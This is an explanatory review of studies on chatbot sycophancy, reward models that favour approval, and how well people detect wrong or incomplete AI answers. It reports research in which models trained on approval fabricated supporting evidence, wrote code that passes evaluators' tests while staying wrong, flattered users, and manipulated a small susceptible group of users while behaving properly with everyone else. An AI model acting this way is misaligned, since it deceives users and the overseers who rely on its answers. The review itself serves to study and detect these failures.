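Unlike debugging problems, many of the questions people ask chatbots about their own lives have no right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This shows that the models often approved of conduct that other people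 had condemned, but it does not measure how far models and people differ in general, because selecting the posts this way fixed the human rate at zero.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from one of these posts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the community. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. The table compares those who received approval with those who received disapproval.

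| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, labelled AI or human | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

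People rated the quality of the approving replies 9–15% higher. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions, and they rated the approving AI 6–8% higher on capability and 6–9% higher on integrity.

In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that people who met the approving AI mentioned objectivity in their comments about as often as people who met the disapproving one. Some called the approving AI "fair" or praised its honest assessment. If they had recognised the sycophancy, they would probably have called it less objective. In the experiment that varied the label, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This is a correlation, and people may call advice objective because it pleases them, but it gives no sign that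 they noticed the sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues gave some participants replies in the manner of a close friend and others the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. The style did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted the AI less and rated its advice lower than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

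These results are seriously limited as evidence about noticing, because each participant met only one kind of reply and the alternative was disapproval instead of balanced advice. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the supposedly non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have rated it lower because it was harsh or, in some cases, wrong. Nobody had established that they were at fault in their own quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. A candid and tactful adviser might have scored better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and add that people often read neutral replies as approval.

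### Experiments in which people lost trust

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that people trusted an agreeable chatbot less. Participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They first answered each question on their own, then gave a final answer after using a chatbot, which was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers all three times, compared with 29 of the 50 given a version built to agree with them.

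Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeable chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly only in this half (p = 0.0016, against 0.26 for the others). But users' comments suggest that people can notice the problem without seeing the correct answers. Of those who never saw them, 16 followed the agreeable chatbot on all three questions, and 15 of these said that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve gave its habit of agreeing with them as the reason. These people would have looked satisfied from usage logs alone.

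Carro describes the chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated, so the study is a poor guide to whether people notice subtler agreement. The study also excluded 70 people, some because their chatbot had started giving accurate answers, which left the more blatant cases in the results. The setup may also have given participants a hint, since many attributed the behaviour to the customised chatbot or to the prompt they had to enter. Some said they would use a chatbot again with instructions that did not ask it to consider their beliefs.

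*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied praise and agreement independently. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either paid compliments or kept a neutral manner, and either adopted the user's opinion or gave a balanced view throughout. Adopting the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it also paid compliments, but had the opposite effects when its manner was neutral.

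Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but start to suspect a motive when they see several together. If so, compliments make people more critical of the agreement, and removing only the compliments could make matters worse because people would trust the agreement more. The experiment doesn't show that anyone was misled, though, because it concerned a matter of opinion and the user might have been right.

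This result is compatible with the finding that tone made no difference to how far advice about quarrels changed people's judgement, because Sun and Wang measured trust. The warm replies in the quarrel experiment also sounded like a friend's, which is different from complimenting someone heavily. On trust, Cheng and colleagues found a weak version of the same pattern, with approval raising people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm.

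### What made the difference

The experiments differ in what participants were doing, how bluntly the chatbot agreed with them, and what they could compare it with.

| Study | Task | Form of the agreement | What participants could compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Repairing programs | Constant, with little flattery | A second chatbot on another program, and performance scores | 7 of 24 described something like sycophancy |
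| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | Approval of the user's conduct, in a warm or neutral tone | Their own view of the quarrel | Higher ratings and more trust |
| Carro | Factual questions | Constant and exaggerated | Knowing that they had guessed and, for half, the correct answers | Less use, and many complaints about agreement |
| Sun and Wang | Opinions on self-driving cars | Adopting the user's view, with or without compliments | The rest of the conversation | Less trust with compliments, more without |

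Blunt agreement was easier to notice, but bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot that Bo and colleagues built also agreed with everything and most students missed it. A likely reason for the difference is that people answering trivia questions often know they are guessing. If someone's guesses are right a third of the time, an honest chatbot would confirm three in a row only once in 27 attempts, so three confirmations look suspicious even to a person who never learns the answers. The students were testing theories that they at least half believed. The coffee-shop owner is even more sure that her company protects her house, so she has no reason to be surprised when a chatbot agrees with her.

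People can therefore notice that a chatbot tends to agree with them without being able to identify a single wrong answer. The more of their wrong guesses it agrees with, the sooner they could notice. If it agrees with half of this person's wrong guesses, it confirms two-thirds of all her guesses instead of one-third, and the excess would reach two standard deviations after about 8 questions. If it agrees with only a tenth of her wrong guesses, it confirms 40% of all her guesses, and she would need about 200 questions. She would also have to keep count and know how often her guesses are right, which people rarely do.

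Real approval gaming is probably selective, because the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreeing with a user's mistake on only some prompts. A chatbot trained on those models' scores would correct its users fairly often, and each correction would give them a reason to believe it the next time it agreed.

Personal stakes may also make people less likely to notice approval gaming. People usually care little about being wrong on a question about Napoleon, but those who ask whether they treated a friend badly have a reason to want one answer, and may not look hard at a chatbot that gives it to them. The experiments do not separate this motive from the lack of a correct answer to check against, since both were present in the questions about quarrels.

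This evidence suggests that people are most likely to notice agreement when it comes with compliments or confirms something they know is a guess, and least likely to notice when a chatbot neutrally agrees with something they already believe. Evidence on praise by itself is limited. Compliments are easy to see, but Sun and Wang found that compliments in general increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence.

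### What one short session leaves out

All of these experiments observed people in a single session. Regular users have more chances to notice approval gaming, because they can ask the same question twice with opposite hints or see a chatbot abandon an answer as soon as they object. Half of the students in the debugging study recalled chatbots contradicting themselves in order to agree, and some had come to treat an upbeat tone as a warning. Students who used chatbots more often were also harmed less by the agreeable one, perhaps because experience had taught them some caution. They were no more likely to recognise the sycophancy, but a study of 24 people could have detected only a very large difference.

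Longer use could also make people less observant. Someone whose chatbot has agreed with her for months may come to see that as normal. Users who dislike the agreement may leave, and those who remain would be the least inclined to object. Cheng and colleagues asked people right after the conversation whether they would use the chatbot again, before they could find out whether refusing to apologise had ended a friendship. Some might have changed their minds later, though they might also have blamed the friend rather than the chatbot.

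A laboratory session also prompts people to reflect in ways that ordinary use does not. The 7 students who described sycophancy did so after trying two chatbots, when an interviewer asked them to compare the two. Ordinary users often have only one chatbot and nobody asking them to assess it, so the proportion who would report sycophancy unprompted is probably much smaller. Users' own accounts of spotting flattery, and their ratings of real conversations, are closer to ordinary use.

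## Experiments on wrong answers and training for approval

The students with faulty programs and the people guessing about Napoleon brought their own mistakes to the chatbot, which only had to agree. A chatbot can also introduce a mistake, as with the coffee shop's break-even figure, and the user may then have no prior belief to compare it with. Researchers have tested how well ordinary readers recognise such mistakes, and whether training a chatbot on approval makes them harder to recognise.

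### What lay readers accept

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed an answer as accurate if nobody chose no and at most two chose maybe (56% of the answers), and as inaccurate if most chose maybe or no (44%). NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

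In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

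Shekar and colleagues stress that people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it sounds, because some of the doctors' answers were terse and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. Six physicians who rated the full set of answers without knowing the source also found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's.

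The gap in rejection rates between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for detection, and it was small. Readers rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart but still accepted most of the inaccurate answers.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor replied that it wouldn't, because this condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A lay reader could easily mistake that answer for careful advice.

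The label "inaccurate" is loose, however. An answer that drew three maybes and one yes counted as inaccurate, although no physician had called it wrong. The physicians who set the labels also knew they were rating an AI, and three of them, who later rated the doctors' answers too, scored the AI significantly lower. Some of the "inaccurate" advice that readers accepted may therefore have been passable.

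Readers' rejections also become less useful to a developer as its model improves. With GPT-3's mix of accurate and inaccurate answers, about two-thirds of the rejected answers would have been inaccurate. If the same readers judged a model that was inaccurate only 5% of the time, and rejected accurate and inaccurate answers at the same rates as before, only about 12% of the rejected answers would be inaccurate, so most of the rejections a developer investigated would be false alarms.

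In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, participants only imagined being the patient. A real patient might know more about the condition and check the answer more carefully, or might want to believe it. The participants also had no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people a reason to look for mistakes by making that their whole task. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some judged GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. Others judged a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

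Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones using a statistic called the AUC. It is the probability that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about reliability that was missing from the models' explanations.

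People were also too confident in the multiple-choice answers, partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right only 50–55% of the time, so a reader who expected normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. The AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many answers are correct.

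In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A", a difference that was not statistically significant. If the people who rate answers for training respond to length in the same way, training will favour longer explanations whether or not the answers improve.

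Wording helped more. When a model wrote that it was not sure, readers' confidence fell, as it should. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, and readers were noticeably better at judging those answers. Even so, readers did not choose better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. The coffee-shop owner would be more careful if she knew that a legal assurance was doubtful, but she still wouldn't know what was in the lease.

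An AUC of 0.59 is close to guessing, but combining many weak judgements could in principle produce an accurate one. If readers' errors were independent and normally distributed, the average confidence of 100 people reading the same answer would have an AUC of about 0.99. In public use, though, readers of the same persuasive explanation tend to miss the same faults. A chatbot's reply also usually has only one reader, so there are no judgements to average unless the same fault recurs in a recognisable form.

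The models in both studies are several generations old, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. The findings about readers should remain relevant for longer, because nothing suggests that people have become much better at checking medical or legal claims by reading them, and the errors that better models still make are probably less obvious.

### The same model before and after training

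Neither study compared a model before and after training on approval, so neither can show what that training contributes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using real people to judge the results.

In their first task, reading comprehension, the model received a question about a long text with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to predict the verdicts of people who had judged arguments about the same collection of texts. The other was trained to predict votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts.

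The second task was writing short programs to solve algorithmic problems. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how reviewers worked and found that they mostly wrote and ran two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This score correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

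The evaluators were more careful than typical chatbot users. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, after dropping applicants who agreed with whatever the model argued. These readers had three minutes per question and could see the full text. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

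| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false approval rate is how often evaluators judge a wrong answer correct. Here it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. In the first reading condition, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

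Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training, so the result did not come from a few easily fooled people.

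Wen and colleagues read the model's answers and the evaluators' comments to see how training had changed the model's arguments. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot because it switched from defending one option to defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for one side, picked out passages that seemed to support it, and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about who gains from open-access publishing, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

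After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led evaluators to rely more on tests, and it made fewer of the out-of-range errors that they look for first.

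Users would find these changes hard to notice for the same reason that the changes raised approval. Training removed contradictions and crashes, the flaws a reader can find without knowing the correct answer, but left the answers wrong.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the approval-like scores. Correctness rose, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false approval rate increased far less. In the reading task, evaluators often said that they were unsure, since the training had not rewarded explanations for persuading them. The control is good evidence that the choice of reward, rather than further training in general, caused the persuasiveness.

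The researchers also tried to detect the errors from the models' internal activations. The method had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

### The dispute over the reading task

Wen and colleagues presented all this as the result of standard training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on the work. While rerunning the code, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

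Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training code cut each one off after a few hundred. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining part was enough to answer the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as missing necessary information. The problem was even more basic for the reward model, which received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the text. It therefore could not reward a correct reading of the text.

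A model in that position can only learn to sound right on most questions, and the scorer can't penalise it for inventing a quotation. Chandna and colleagues argue that anyone running such training commercially would treat both problems as serious bugs.

They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. Both the model and the reward model received the whole text. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in longer texts, had it reason before answering instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original had stayed near 50%. (The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

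The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran a further test. They kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened texts and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which confirms that access to the text makes a large difference. But the decline in accuracy during the original training did not recur. This fits poorly with the critique's claim that the two input problems were entirely responsible for the gaming, because both problems were still present. The different model or the new instructions must have played some part, and Chandna and colleagues did not separate the two. They also count training as gaming only if accuracy falls while the score rises. A model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would not count as gaming under that definition, but would still fit what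 Wen and colleagues described.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, partly, they say, because of a tight computing budget, and they did not repeat the human study. Their result therefore shows that a model with proper inputs becomes more accurate, but not whether its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Both could happen if, for example, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would then wrongly approve about 24 before training and 20 afterwards. Users would be slightly better off overall, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

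The programming inputs were less damaged. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would still be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

The original researchers reply, in the longer, online-forum version of the critique, that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They withheld the text from the reward model to imitate human raters, who have no time to check every claim against a long article. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies without the computing resources of OpenAI or Anthropic may well have the same problem. They stand by calling the behaviour unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for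 doing so, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened texts. Some raters do judge an argument without reading the source, and the theory of partly informed raters predicts what training on their judgements will do. However, the paper claimed to study ordinary practice, and it did not discuss the decision to shorten the texts or the decision to withhold them from the reward model. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the text is not among them, but few readers would have noticed this.

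Still, showing a model only a tenth of the relevant text is more realistic than it sounds. The chatbot that assures the coffee-shop owner that her house is safe hasn't seen her lease. A candid adviser would say that it hadn't seen the lease, but the model in the reading task had to pick an answer and defend it. The experiment therefore shows what training does to a model that can't find the truth, isn't allowed to say so, and is graded by a scorer that can't check its answers. It isn't known how often commercial training combines these conditions, and the size of the effect in the reading task shouldn't be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots.

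The critique doesn't undermine the human measurements. Evaluators who had the full text approved wrong answers far more often after the model was trained, whatever had made it persuasive. The programming result also mostly holds, though the reward there was for passing two easy tests, not for people's ratings. Together, the results show that training can make wrong answers much more convincing to careful, paid evaluators without anyone intending it, but not that this happens whenever a company trains on approval.

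### When only a few users are fooled

Chandna and colleagues do not doubt the general danger. They distinguish training on paid annotators' ratings, which was the subject of the dispute, from training on users' own feedback, and accept that the latter has already taught production systems to mislead people. Carroll had earlier co-written an experiment on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win good ratings from users whom another language model simulated. (This is a different paper from the 2026 one in which OpenAI researchers simulated deployment.)

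The simulated users wanted things like emotional support, help with a booking, or advice about a harmful habit. The chatbots reliably learned to game the feedback, for instance by encouraging some users' harmful behaviour and telling others that a failed booking had succeeded.

When only 2% of the users in a mixed group were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots still learned to identify and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Of the findings, this one matters most for detection.

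Almost any outsider who read a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged someone's drug habit would object. But outsiders get normal replies, and the people who receive the bad ones reward them. This becomes unchecked gaming because the only people who see the fault approve of it. There would be few complaints, and ratings would look healthy. If 50 volunteers drawn at random from the same population tried the chatbot, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was susceptible, and any who were might enjoy the conversation.

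Reading other people's conversations would work much better. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 susceptible ones, and an auditor would need no special knowledge to see what was wrong. A relative looking over the user's shoulder could also notice the problem and publish what she saw. So the number of users helps here only if somebody other than the user reads the conversation.

During training, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and having another model remove problematic conversations. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

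Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can produce when the incentive exists, but not how often real people respond this way. Real users probably show subtler signs of susceptibility, and a company's other training objectives would discourage the manipulation. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has far more information about its users than one that starts fresh each time.

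### Giving evaluators help

Developers can respond by improving the evaluators. The people in Wen and colleagues' study worked alone with a time limit, and a second AI system could have pointed out problems for them to check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead readers. Finding planted flaws matters because an assistant that finds only careless mistakes would do little against errors that training has made convincing. Wen and colleagues note that most later work on helping evaluators has not been tested on such misleading errors.

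McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code that chatbots had written. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic model's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. This is direct evidence that raters had approved many mistakes in the data used to train a commercial chatbot, although it doesn't show how much those mistakes affected the chatbot.

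The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. An evaluator who can't tell a real bug from an invented one is in much the same position as before, but now has two systems to judge. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they filtered its output to some extent. But those reviewers were programmers, and the coffee-shop owner would find it harder to choose between a chatbot's answer that her house is safe and a critic's objection that it isn't, though the disagreement might lead her to ask a lawyer.

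Debate takes advantage of such disagreement. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who can't see the source decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of texts as Wen and colleagues. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, so whether debate helps clearly depends on how it is set up.

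The debate study used a tool that checked quotations against the source text. Wen and colleagues took the judgements for one of their reward models from this study but, as Chandna and colleagues point out, left the tool out. It would have marked an invented passage, like the one that convinced the evaluator about open-access publishing, as absent from the source. Such a check is cheap, needs no expertise, and would work as well for ordinary users as for paid raters. It can't detect a real quotation taken out of context or a missing warning.

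Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A critic model built from much the same data as the chatbot may therefore miss a caveat that the chatbot left out. If a developer then trains the chatbot on the approval of people who rely on that critic, the errors most likely to remain are those that neither the people nor the critic notices.

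## Expert checks: missing caveats and unsupported claims in ordinary answers

Omissions are harder for a careful reader to notice than wrong sums or invented quotations, because there is nothing on the page to question. Most of the evidence about omissions therefore comes from people who compared chatbots' answers with a source document, or with a specialist's list of what the answer should have contained.

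### Why readers miss what isn't there

Readers usually check whether each statement in an answer is true, but an answer can pass that test and still leave out something important. To notice the omission, a reader has to compare the answer with a more complete one. Omissions can also make an answer more appealing by making it shorter and more definite.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised the trial by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, a broader claim than the trial's conclusion.

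| | The trial's conclusion | Llama 3.3's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not mentioned |
| Compared with | A placebo | Not mentioned |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not mentioned |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Not mentioned |
| Body mass index | No effect | Not mentioned |
| Form of the claim | The drug "was superior" | The drug "is" effective and safe |

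Nothing in the summary is obviously false, but a parent could easily take "effective" to mean better than the usual treatment, when the conclusion only compares the drug with a placebo. Twenty-six weeks is also short for a disease that can last for decades, and a parent who has heard that similar drugs cause weight loss would want to know that this one had no effect on body mass index. Anyone could find these limits in the abstract in a minute, without medical training, but a parent who asked for a summary to avoid reading the abstract would have no reason to look.

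### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Two researchers judged whether each text's conclusions were restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category without a qualifier such as "many" or a percentage, reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, judged 100 of the texts. Agreement was good (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

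The table gives the number of texts with generalised conclusions, out of 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them.

| | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
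| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, measured as the excess over the 20 original abstracts. For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. A user who asks for accuracy to avoid the problem may therefore get a more sweeping summary and trust it more.

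The measure also counts changes that would mislead hardly anyone. One original reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true, so their figures measure how often models drop limits but not how often readers form a false belief. The paper also overstates the contrast between developers. It lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise and Claude 3.7 among those that don't, based on 41 generalised summaries against 40.

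Lay readers seem to take sweeping claims more literally than specialists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared in a sweeping present-tense version, a past-tense version or a hedged version (with "might" or "the study suggests"). On a five-point scale, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the sweeping versions 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than lay readers did on how widely the conclusions applied, and about 0.2 points lower on credibility. Researchers apparently supply some of the missing limits themselves. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the sweeping versions even higher ratings than lay readers did, so automated graders may miss this fault.

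### Whether approval removes the caveats

People often say they want caution, but they may not reward it when they rate particular conclusions. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a typical finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the sweeping claim. But when human participants and two chatbots rated individual conclusions, their pooled credibility scores were slightly lower for hedged versions than for sweeping ones (by 0.14 points). Part of the mismatch may come from the word "might", which many participants found too vague. Training on approval uses ratings of particular answers, not people's general views about how to report science.

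*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined whether raters disliked hedging in the data that developers use to train models. In a group of public datasets of human preferences, hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters penalised such expressions of doubt but did not favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

Raters showed a slight tendency to penalise doubt, and a reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger one. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the standard formula for reward models, that gap predicts a 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain version. The exact figure means little, because the test used openings with no answer attached, unlike normal training examples. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed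 certainty, while the version with RLHF did the opposite.

The raters may have had a good reason to reject hedged answers, since those answers may often have been wrong. When the same researchers asked models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confident ones. This objection does not apply to the reward-model test, since those openings contained no answer that could be wrong.

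Removing a hedge also changes what readers do. In an experiment with 25 people and difficult questions about capital cities, participants relied on a plain statement nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an emphatic one. When the statement was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model can therefore make an answer seem certain by leaving out hedges.

Reward models are still commonly biased against answers that express uncertainty, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). A reward model that knows the subject should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. The paper's correction significantly reduced the bias in every model tested, so developers who look for the bias can reduce it. The correction also increased the preference for hedging in general, which has its own drawbacks.

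Approval is therefore a plausible cause of overgeneralised summaries, as Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture. They also suggest that later training may have damaged skills the models had earlier, or that models picked up the habit from scientists, who often overgeneralise too. They see some support for the approval conjecture in ChatGPT-4.5's relatively low rate of overgeneralisation, because it was a preview release and not a finished product, but this support is weak because a preview can go through the same training on ratings. The large differences between models count against any simple explanation. Anthropic has also trained on human preferences, yet its Claude models stayed closest to the originals.

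### Clinical advice with steps missing

Omissions matter more when the answer is a treatment plan. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with incidental details changed to protect patients. For each case they listed many things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). In total, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and it counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

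In the 2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 notable models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The models' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Taking no action would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of these models.

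The practising doctors who asked these questions still needed a specialist to see what was missing, and a patient would be far less likely to notice. Generalists can fill some of the gaps, however. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. Those who had a chat interface to GPT-5.4 often left out its good recommendations, but they also included appropriate steps that it had missed. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the model produced alone.

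The omission rate partly reflects strict marking. An automated grader compared each answer with the physicians' list and often counted a step as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both doctors and models may have treated as outside the scope of the question. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates of harm in practice.

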